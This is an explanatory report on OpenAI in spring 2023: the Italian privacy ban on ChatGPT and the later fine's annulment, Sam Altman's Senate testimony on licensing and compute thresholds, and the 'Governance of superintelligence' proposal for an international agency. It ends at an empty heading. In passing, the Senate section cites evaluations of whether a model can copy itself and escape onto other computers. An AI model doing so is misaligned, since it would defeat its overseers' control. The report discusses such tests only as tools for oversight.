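# OpenAI from April to June 2023: the Senate testimony, "Governance of superintelligence" and the public campaign for AI regulation

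## Where did OpenAI stand in April 2023, and how did it end the Italian ban on ChatGPT?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Between April and June 2023 its leaders asked the US Senate to license the most capable AI models, proposed an international agency to oversee future ones, and signed a public statement on the risk that AI could cause human extinction. During this period the company was also negotiating with an existing regulator, Italy's data protection authority, whose order had led OpenAI to switch off ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March.

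OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview. In March 2023 it released GPT-4, a more capable language model (a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word), to subscribers and software developers. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, chief executive Sam Altman (2023) said that a nonprofit charity fully controlled the subsidiary that did OpenAI's commercial work. Investors and employees could profit only up to a fixed cap, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft, which announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023, had no seat on the board. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In 2023 OpenAI also wrote about superintelligence, meaning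 future AI dramatically more capable than even AGI.

On March 22 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. Altman addressed the call for a pause at the Senate hearing in May. On April 5 OpenAI published a post, "Our approach to AI safety", describing more than six months of work on GPT-4 before its release. The company wrote that regulation was needed to make sure powerful systems go through rigorous safety evaluations. The post also covered privacy and children. That day, OpenAI's managers were on a video call with the Italian authority.

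### The leak and the block

The Italian case began on March 20, 2023, when a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. According to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Italian authority's final decision, strangers could also have seen subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. The leak may have affected 440 people in Italy. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day. On March 23 it reported the leak to the data protection authority in Ireland, where it was about to set up a subsidiary, and it later said it had expected the Irish authority to pass the news on.

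The Italian authority, known as the Garante, learned of the leak from the press and then examined much broader issues. On March 30 its president issued an urgent order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, on four grounds. OpenAI had not properly told users, or people who appeared on web pages used to train ChatGPT, what the company did with their data. It had no evident legal basis for that training. ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about real people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. And OpenAI had no filter to check users' ages, although it meant the service for people over 13.

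The order limited the processing of personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI itself then closed ChatGPT to Italian users, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the case. Newspapers called the order a ban. The company had 20 days to reply. Altman wrote on Twitter that OpenAI would "of course defer" to the Italian government, The Decoder (2023) reported.

### The terms of April 11

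OpenAI and the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali agreed on terms for lifting the ban in less than two weeks. OpenAI offered a meeting on April 3, and in letters of April 6 and 7 it promised to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the order. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then listed nine measures. OpenAI had to complete seven of them by April 30, and the block would end once it had done so. The table groups the nine measures by subject.

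| What the Garante ordered | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the use of personal data in training, to users and non-users, and show users the notice before sign-up | April 30 | Published the notice and put links on the home, log-in and sign-up pages |
| Let users and non-users object to training on their data | April 30 | Opened an online form, and a separate opt-out for users' conversations |
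| Correct false personal data or, where that is impossible, erase them | April 30 | Offered erasure and went on researching correction |
| Stop relying on contract as the legal basis for training on users' data | April 30 | Chose "legitimate interests" |
| Ask users their age and keep minors out | April 30 | Kept out under-13s; admitted those aged 13 to 17 who declared a parent's consent |
| Plan real age verification, then introduce it | May 31 for the plan, September 30 for the start | Listed five methods in May; named a supplier on September 29 |
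| Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed in advance | May 15 | Ran newspaper items and a web page without prior agreement |

Under the GDPR, a company may process personal data only on one of six legal bases. One of these, contract, lets the company use the data it needs to deliver the service a person signed up for. This covers answering a user's question, because ChatGPT must process the question to answer it. Contract is a poor fit for training, because OpenAI can answer a user without training its next model on the conversation, and a person whose name only appears on a web page has no contract with OpenAI.

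The Garante left OpenAI two possible legal bases for training on personal data, consent and legitimate interests. Consent would have required asking people first. Legitimate interests is more flexible, and lets a company process personal data for its own purpose if the processing is necessary and the person's rights do not outweigh that purpose. The person can object, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. OpenAI's privacy notice named legitimate interests as the basis for training and kept contract as the basis for running the service. The right to object to training made the opt-out forms legally necessary.

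In practice, people's data went into training unless they acted. Most had little reason to act, because they had never dealt with OpenAI. The company told the Garante in November 2023 that more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It also said it could not exclude personal information from the outset, because its models needed some to learn how language works.

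The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) tried the new form in the week of the relaunch and found that the link worked, but could not tell whether "anything inside the system happens after opting out". It also noted that it was still unsettled whether OpenAI had a valid basis for the data it had already used. OpenAI gave a partial answer at a hearing before the Garante in April 2024. It said that when it accepts an erasure request, it keeps the information out of ChatGPT's answers and filters it from the training of future models, steps that leave the existing model unchanged.

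### What was still owed after April 28

ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, four weeks after the block. Italian users saw a "welcome back" window with links to the new notices and a question about their age. Correcting false statements was still "technically impossible", according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT is back in Italy* (2023), so people could ask only for erasure. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI extended many of the changes to the rest of Europe. The Garante welcomed the progress but kept its investigation open and reminded the company that it still had to introduce an age check that did not depend on the user's word and carry out the information campaign.

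The campaign went badly. On May 15, the deadline, OpenAI told the Garante that it had already carried out the campaign. Its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had given an interview to the newspaper *La Repubblica*, and notices had appeared in that paper and in *La Stampa*. OpenAI also had a page on its website and proposed to make an educational video with the regulator. It had run nothing on radio or television and had not cleared any of the content beforehand. On May 18, two days after Altman's appearance in the Senate, the Garante replied with "strong opposition". OpenAI then offered broadcast messages. In June the Garante judged the plans for newspapers and television below expectations and refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

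Age verification went more smoothly. On May 31, OpenAI sent the Garante five possible methods and said that Europe had no common position on the subject. The Garante replied that the choice was OpenAI's responsibility. On September 29, one day before the deadline, OpenAI named Yoti, an age-checking firm, as its supplier. Users could show an identity document or let Yoti estimate their age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years, a wide margin for telling a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old. Yoti would pass only the result to OpenAI. The system was only for users in Italy.

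So OpenAI moved fastest on the measures it had to complete before ChatGPT could return to Italy. Once the service was back, the Garante had much less leverage, and OpenAI did not meet the condition that required it to work out a text with the regulator.

### The fine and its annulment

The Garante brought formal charges in January 2024. Its final decision, dated November 2, 2024 and announced on December 20, fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023, and ordered it to run a new six-month campaign. Of the fine, €9 million was for launching ChatGPT without an established legal basis for training, adequate notices or age checks. Another €320,000 was for failing to report the leak to Italy, and the remaining €5.68 million was for the earlier campaign. The Garante did not fine OpenAI over false statements about people. It considered that problem ongoing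 and referred it to the Irish authority.

OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had begun as a research preview, that it had not foreseen a mass consumer service, and that the GDPR came to apply only once people in the EU had discovered ChatGPT and begun using it as a service. Its lawyers had started to document the legal basis in January 2023 and had a first draft on February 24, before the Garante stepped in. OpenAI attributed the problem with the campaign to a misunderstanding and said it had no marketing department at the time. The Garante answered that a company must comply before it processes people's data, and that waiting until a product succeeds is itself negligence. The Garante's argument seems stronger on the legal basis, since by OpenAI's own dates the paperwork began six weeks after the launch.

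OpenAI could have closed the matter by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it went to court instead. In March 2025 the court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on March 18, 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision that had imposed it.

The judge, Damiana Colla, ruled only on who had the power to punish OpenAI, not on whether it had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company established in the EU answers for cross-border processing mainly to one lead authority, in the country of its main establishment. A company without an EU establishment can face every national authority separately. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. The Irish authority recognised its Dublin subsidiary on February 15, 2024, about three weeks after the Garante brought its charges and almost nine months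 before it decided the case.

The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then. Colla disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company sets up in the EU during the case. The Garante pointed to a line saying the opinion dealt "mainly" with continuing violations, but the judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". She added that an authority would otherwise have to decide whether a violation had ended, which is part of the merits, before anyone knew if it had the power to hear the case. Regulators in other countries had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

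*Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) calls the Italian fine the only final GDPR decision in Europe on the period when generative AI reached the public. It credits the 2023 block with more lasting results than the fine, because within weeks people had a privacy notice and a way to opt out.

Legal commentators disagree about whether anyone can still rule on the launch. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, presumes that the Irish authority will take up the charges. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, argues that it may be unable to, because a lead authority draws its power from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI's conduct came before that establishment existed. On this view, a company could launch across Europe without an office there,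 open one during the investigations, and leave no regulator able to punish what it had done. The judge assumed that Ireland would inherit the case but did not explain how its power could cover earlier conduct, so the objection has some force. *Establish, Then Escape?* suggests that the question may need to go to the EU's Court of Justice. In March the Garante was still waiting for the judge's reasons before deciding whether to appeal, and in June ADVANT Nctm described the Italian chapter as closed "for now".

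## What did Altman ask the Senate to do?

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that could refuse companies like OpenAI permission to build or release their most capable models. He testified beside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), covers almost three hours of questions. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not remember large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

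### An agency, tests and audits

Altman gave his fullest answer when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Kennedy told them to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that Congress might regulate it badly anyway, and that someone in the field might use it, deliberately or not, "to kill all of us".

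Altman asked the Senate to create a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. The agency would enforce safety standards built on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something seriously harmful. His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. A model would have to pass specific tests before release. Experts from outside both the company and the agency would audit whether the model met the standards.

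Kennedy asked for written details and later for a specific list of the tests a model must pass. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) replied on June 22 by describing OpenAI's own process, in which an internal safety board reviewed models likely to have new or much greater abilities. OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets, such as the share of answers in a risk category that a model must refuse. At other times it judged more broadly whether its understanding of the risks had "converged". Altman enclosed the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's published account of that model's risks, and wrote that several laboratories were still developing standardized evaluations.

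This was a fair description of how a company makes its own decisions, but a licensing agency needs a standard for passing that an outsider can apply. Five weeks after the hearing, OpenAI did not have one to offer.

Altman's wording also shifted from one document to the next.

| Occasion | What he proposed | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| Written testimony for May 16 | "licensing or registration requirements", with incentives to comply | Those above "a crucial threshold of capabilities" |
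| Opening speech, May 16 | "licensing and testing requirements" | Those above "a threshold of capabilities" |
| Answer to Kennedy, May 16 | A license that an agency can revoke, with required tests and audits | Any effort above "a certain scale of capabilities" |
| Written answers, June 22 | "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" | Future models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe |

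Congress could have followed Altman's written testimony by only requiring companies to register their models, which means telling the government about them. At the hearing he went further and supported licensing, which makes companies wait for permission. When Senator Lindsey Graham proposed an agency that could put a company out of business by withdrawing its license, Altman agreed that the agency should "clearly" have that power. In his June answers, he still supported licensing and compared it with the rules for air travel, drug manufacturing and banking. He left open how to define the models covered and how to spare smaller firms.

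### Who would have needed a license?

No model on the market in May 2023 would have needed a license under Altman's proposal. Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for such a vast technology, and pointed out that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without one. Altman agreed and said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to AGI, which might take a long time.

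Marcus instead wanted the size of a product's audience to trigger a review like the one the Food and Drug Administration carries out on new drugs. Before releasing a product to about 100 million people, a company would have to show outside scientists that the benefits outweigh the harms. ChatGPT itself would probably have needed approval under this rule.

Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman to define what the law would cover. Altman said the easiest approach was a compute threshold, based on the number of calculations used in training. He preferred a capability threshold, which he thought harder to write but more accurate. His examples were a model that can influence a person's behavior or beliefs and a model that could help create novel biological agents.

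The persuasion example complicates his answer to Hirono. Earlier in the hearing he had told Senator Josh Hawley that existing models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election coming the next year. Marcus had cited an early study in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. Read literally, a persuasion threshold would have covered models already in use. Congress would have had to define how much persuasion was too much, and nobody at the hearing tried to do so.

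A compute threshold is simpler to apply. A standard estimate of training compute is

6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model and tokens are the words or word fragments it trains on. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

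6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 operations.

Later rules set their thresholds well above this. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about 32 times GPT-3's total. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10^26, about 320 times GPT-3's total, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of frontier models, also uses 10^26. None of the three requires a license. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the model most discussed at the hearing, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would put it above the European threshold and below both American ones.

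A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had been halving the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that first takes 10^26 operations to train would take 5 × 10^25 after eight months and 1.25 × 10^25 after two years. The ability would be just as dangerous, but within months a law with a threshold of 10^26 would no longer cover new models that had it. To keep covering them, a regulator would have to cut the threshold to an eighth of its original level in two years. Meanwhile, developers use more compute, so a fixed threshold also covers more and more models that have become ordinary. Altman told Ossoff that the number would have to change and could go down "as we discover more efficient algorithms".

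Capability thresholds avoid this drift, but a developer can't test what a model does until the model exists, whereas it can count the operations training will use before training begins. Altman's written testimony and opening speech asked for rules on development as well as release, so the rules would have needed a compute threshold or a forecast of capability anyway.

Both kinds of line can also miss what people build around a model. Marcus's example was Auto-GPT, open-source software that let a language model use the internet and write code with little supervision. Developers built it within weeks of OpenAI's release of plugins for ChatGPT, without a new training run. Altman conceded to Senator Peter Welch that "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model".

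### The pause and the worst fear

Hawley raised the March open letter and asked whether the laboratories should stop for six months. Altman said OpenAI had waited a long time before releasing GPT-4, was not training GPT-5 and did not plan to start in the next six months. But he rejected a "calendar-clock pause" because he did not know what anyone would do when the six months ended. He wanted audits and safety standards that a model must meet before training. He also expected that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and have to stop.

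As Altman argued, standards would give a pause a purpose, but the ones he preferred did not exist yet, and the pause proposed in the letter was partly meant to allow time to write them. Hawley made much the same point to Montgomery, who doubted that a pause was practical. Marcus had signed the letter "spiritually, not literally" and wanted to hold back mass release rather than research. Senator Cory Booker said that no institution could enforce a pause and that "nobody's pausing".

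Altman was less direct about the danger that licensing was meant to prevent. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, suggested that he might have meant jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. Marcus then told the senators that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. When pressed again, Altman said he feared most that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He did not mention extinction, which was the subject of a statement he signed two weeks later.

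### The objections in the room

Montgomery opposed a new agency when Graham asked her about one. IBM wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for uses where mistakes do the most harm, such as elections. Companies would have to disclose what data they trained on and assess the effects of high-risk systems. She argued that existing regulators could start at once, whereas a new agency might delay action on present harms. Senator Chris Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so it is hard to know in advance which use-based rules should apply to it.

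Hirono's point is strong for the dangers Altman had in mind, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon will not declare that use. Montgomery's approach is better suited to decisions such as lending and hiring, where a known company uses AI for a known purpose. The license Altman proposed would not have addressed those decisions in 2023. Later in the hearing, Montgomery told Booker that she could also envision the need for a specialized agency, so she disagreed with Altman less than it had first seemed.

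Marcus and Hawley both raised the risk of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the companies it is meant to control. Marcus warned of rules that achieve little except to "keep out the little players" who cannot afford to comply. Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, as had happened in America for a hundred years. Altman addressed the concern just before Marcus spoke, when he told Welch that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, leaving room for startups, open-source projects and independent researchers. He also saw an advantage in having few companies at the frontier, since there would be fewer to watch.

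A high threshold protects a startup that stays small, but it does less for one that catches up, which would need permission from an agency whose tests the established companies had helped to write. Their influence might begin with suggesting who should run the agency. When Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman said that he loved his current job and offered to send the senator names of people who could. But Altman also told Booker that the cost of training already kept the number of frontier developers small. If that is right, a license would add only a little to the existing barrier.

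Altman's own finances bear on this objection. He told Kennedy that he was paid enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI". OpenAI's web page on its structure later said that he held no equity directly but had an indirect interest through a small investment in OpenAI by a fund of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. In December 2024 he said at a *New York Times* conference that he had also once had a stake through a fund of the investment firm Sequoia. His answer to Kennedy was therefore accurate about shares in his own name but did not mention indirect holdings. The sums appear to have been small, but several senators had treated his apparent lack of a financial stake as a reason to trust him.

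Hawley preferred lawsuits to an agency. He suggested that Congress create a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue its maker, alone or in a class action. Altman asked, "Can't people sue us?" and agreed that clearer laws would help. Marcus thought litigation could take a decade or more and would poorly suit some harms, such as a foreign campaign producing billions of pieces of false information. Hawley answered that the threat of a large judgment changes behavior long before a verdict, and asked whether courts were really slower than Congress.

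The right to sue has a large advantage over licensing because nobody has to define a dangerous capability in advance. It is weakest against the catastrophe in Kennedy's question, where the damage could exceed what a company could pay. In his June answers, Altman said AI companies, businesses that build on their models, and users should share responsibility, each for the choices they control. He warned that overly strict liability rules would lead companies to censor their models, and that overly lax rules would let a company profit at society's expense.

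Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for two decades, supported regulation but doubted that a new agency would be enough. He said that Congress could create ten agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them". None of the witnesses addressed this. The outside auditors Altman proposed would supply some of the missing expertise, but someone in government would still have to judge the auditors. Altman also told Durbin that regulation would have to be global to be effective, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency and the limited supply of advanced chips. OpenAI developed this argument the following week.

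### From licensing to testing without a veto

OpenAI's first major test on regulation after the hearing was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors, but they would not have needed a license. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill would drive talent out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI could claim some consistency, since Altman had asked for a federal regulator in 2023, but it had opposed a milder measure than he requested when Congress was not close to passing anything comparable.

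Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a Commerce Committee hearing about winning the AI race. He said that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He still accepted some federal regulation if it was light and replaced a patchwork of state laws. In 2023 he had told Welch that one danger of an agency was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". By 2025 that danger was his main argument, and he no longer proposed licensing.

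In June 2026 he made the same case in private. President Trump had just signed an order asking companies to voluntarily submit models for up to 30 days of government testing before full release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, reported that Altman was urging lawmakers to reject mandatory approvals and to fund more testing and more scientists at the Commerce Department. OpenAI's public proposal went further than the order. It would have made federal evaluations mandatory for the most capable models, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026), but would not have let regulators decide whether a company could release a model.

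Audits were part of the same package. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* lists independent assessment, incident reporting, security requirements and whistleblower protections among OpenAI's proposals, all modelled on state laws in California, New York and Illinois. In exchange, Congress would override state laws on frontier safety. So OpenAI still supported the tests and audits from Altman's answer to Kennedy, but had turned against giving a regulator the power to refuse permission.

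By September OpenAI's tone was more urgent. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules based on capability (Lehane, 2026). He also promised support for state bills until Congress acted, and OpenAI endorsed four in California, including two on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. OpenAI then supported parts of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was its first endorsement of a federal mandate for outside audits, according to CBS News (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

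OpenAI's September requests also included "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). That could mean that a company must complete certain tests before release, or that it must pass them. Only a requirement to pass would bring back something like the 2023 license. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, returned to capability thresholds, proposing that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before moving past each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a call for AI laboratories to agree on limits. The education technologist Stephen Downes read it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits (*People must remain in control of the future*, 2026).

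The United States still had no AI licensing agency in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, as OpenAI had wanted in June. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to what Altman described to Kennedy, because it would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release.

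Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would effectively formalize the Trump administration's current approach, which suggests that the review Trump introduced as voluntary in June had become harder to refuse. A White House task force had also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. But Congress had not passed a law letting any agency grant or revoke licenses for AI models.

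## What did "Governance of superintelligence" propose, and could it work?

On May 22, 2023, six days after the Senate hearing, Altman published a post with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Altman had asked the Senate for an American agency, while OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for an international one to oversee systems far more capable than any on the market. The post is about 800 words long and names institutions and powers without working out their design.

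### The argument

"Governance of superintelligence" called it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest companies. It argued that superintelligence would be more powerful than any technology people had dealt with. Superintelligence might also pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster, so governments could not wait for accidents and then react. The paper compared it to nuclear energy and synthetic biology.

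"Governance of superintelligence" gave two reasons for building superintelligence at all. The first was that OpenAI expected it to lead to a much better world. The second was that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because the rewards are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, and more and more developers are trying. Stopping them would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

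Simple arithmetic supports the claim that stopping gets harder. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Epoch AI estimated, the compute needed for a given ability halves 7.5 times in five years:

10^26 ÷ 2^7.5 ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations.

An ability that first took 10^26 operations to train would then take less than twice the compute used to train GPT-3, so a ban would have to cover many more laboratories than it did at the start.

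But the international agency proposed in the same post would face this problem too, because it would also have to find every project above its threshold. And an agency that could enforce a yearly limit on progress could, in principle, set the limit at zero. "Governance of superintelligence" does not explain why enforcing a halt would require global surveillance but enforcing a limit would not. One possible answer is that companies have less reason to hide from a rule that lets them keep working. That would make a limit easier to enforce than a ban, but it would not show that a ban is impossible.

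### Three proposals and an exemption

"Governance of superintelligence" proposed that the leading developers coordinate so that safety work and society could keep up with AI development. It suggested two ways to do this. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would become part of, or developers could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year, backed by a new organization.

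Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, develops a version of the joint project in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). He proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies train the largest models together at heavily secured sites. He argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than a race between companies or national projects. But his plan leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase, so for years China could see the partnership as one side of a race.

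The yearly limit needs a unit of measurement, and the authors did not suggest one. Compute is the obvious candidate. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, which came out four years earlier, so OpenAI's largest training runs grew about tenfold a year. Suppose a regulator let them only double each year. At Epoch AI's rate, algorithms would still become about 2.83 times as efficient over the same year, and the effective growth would be

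2 × 2.83 ≈ 5.7 times a year.

That is a real slowdown, but the regulator would control only part of the growth. Effective compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do, and a dangerous ability might still appear suddenly.

The second proposal was "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The AI agency would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, test them against safety standards, require audits, and restrict how systems were deployed and secured. It would focus on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country. Companies would first voluntarily adopt some of the rules the agency might one day impose, then individual countries would make their own rules, and the agency would follow.

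"Governance of superintelligence" also called for research on how to make a superintelligence safe, which it described as an open question. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team for this under Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both men had resigned. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), an early scholarly proposal, suggested an international AI Safety Project that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. Such a project would not depend on one company's priorities.

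"Governance of superintelligence" proposed exempting companies and open-source projects from "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" for models below a "significant capability threshold". It described the risks of existing systems as similar to those of other Internet technologies, and warned that holding weaker systems to the same standards as superintelligence would dilute the focus on superintelligence. As with the license Altman had described to the Senate, the strictest rules OpenAI supported would not burden the company for some time.

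### What the IAEA can and cannot do

The IAEA, founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses into weapons. The commitment they verify comes from a separate agreement, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats this arrangement as a model for AI, with a treaty to set the commitments and an agency to verify them. OpenAI's post proposed an agency but did not propose a treaty.

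Much of the IAEA's work is bookkeeping. A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with their own measurements. For each facility they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

If the result is larger than measurement error can explain, someone may have removed material. The IAEA also uses on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). When routine information is not enough, it can seek a special inspection.

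The inspectors report to the agency's Board of Governors, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. The IAEA cannot stop a country itself. In 1993, North Korea refused a special inspection, and the board referred the case to the Security Council. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, the IAEA's authority covers verification and reporting, while national authorities regulate and protect nuclear plants. OpenAI's post therefore proposed several powers that countries have never given the IAEA.

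| Power in OpenAI's post | The IAEA's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|
| Inspect systems | Inspects declared sites, with wider access where a country has agreed to it |
| Require audits | Checks a country's nuclear records against measurements |
| Test compliance with safety standards | Publishes safety standards, but national regulators enforce the rules |
| Restrict deployment | None; countries decide which reactors may run |
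| Set levels of security | Gives advice, but countries are responsible for guarding their sites |

A closer precedent is the Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed in 1946. It would have owned or managed the most dangerous nuclear activities worldwide. The Soviet Union rejected it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded eleven years later, was much weaker.

Inspecting an AI model is also harder than inspecting a nuclear plant. An inspector can weigh plutonium without knowing how to design a bomb. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that AI capabilities have no comparable physical quantity to measure, and that an inspector must be about as capable as the developer to verify them. An international agency would compete for such people with the companies it inspects.

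### Copies, companies and the missing bargain

The IAEA's bookkeeping works because uranium can't be copied. A trained model is a file, so a thief could copy it without the accounts showing a loss. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, the level likely to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

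Altman partly answered this in the Senate when he pointed to the narrow supply chain for advanced chips. Chips are physical objects, so an agency could count them much as the IAEA counts nuclear material. The supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Belfield notes that each product nuclear exporters have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

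His plan gives every advanced chip an identification number and tracks it from owner to owner, with random audits. Auditors could also send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data center. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing.

Counting chips could reveal a large secret training run, but it would do little about a stolen model, because running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training the model. Belfield also concedes that his proposals become much less attractive if better algorithms or training across many sites reduce the need for huge data centers.

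The IAEA also deals with governments, whereas private companies build the leading AI models. Belfield proposes that each country regulate its own developers while an international agency monitors the national systems. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites precedents in civil aviation and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short. This approach fits the order of steps in OpenAI's post, but it requires the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, to regulate them first.

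The hardest problem is giving countries a reason to join. As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* explains, countries accept nuclear inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Belfield would instead offer access to the most advanced chips, which countries could import only if the agency had certified their rules. That could persuade a country with no chip industry, but it would give China another reason to develop its own and offer little to the United States, whose companies already design the best chips.

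*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 proposal for a "Grand Bargain", in which the United States and China would start negotiating at once and set up an initial agency by 2028. It also warns that diplomacy moves more slowly than AI and that industry might capture the agency. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, says that Hiroshima gave governments a shared sense of danger that they do not yet have about AI.

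Nuclear history suggests how long this might take. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came eleven years after the founding of the IAEA, and "Governance of superintelligence" said AI might surpass experts in most fields within ten years.

### The extinction statement

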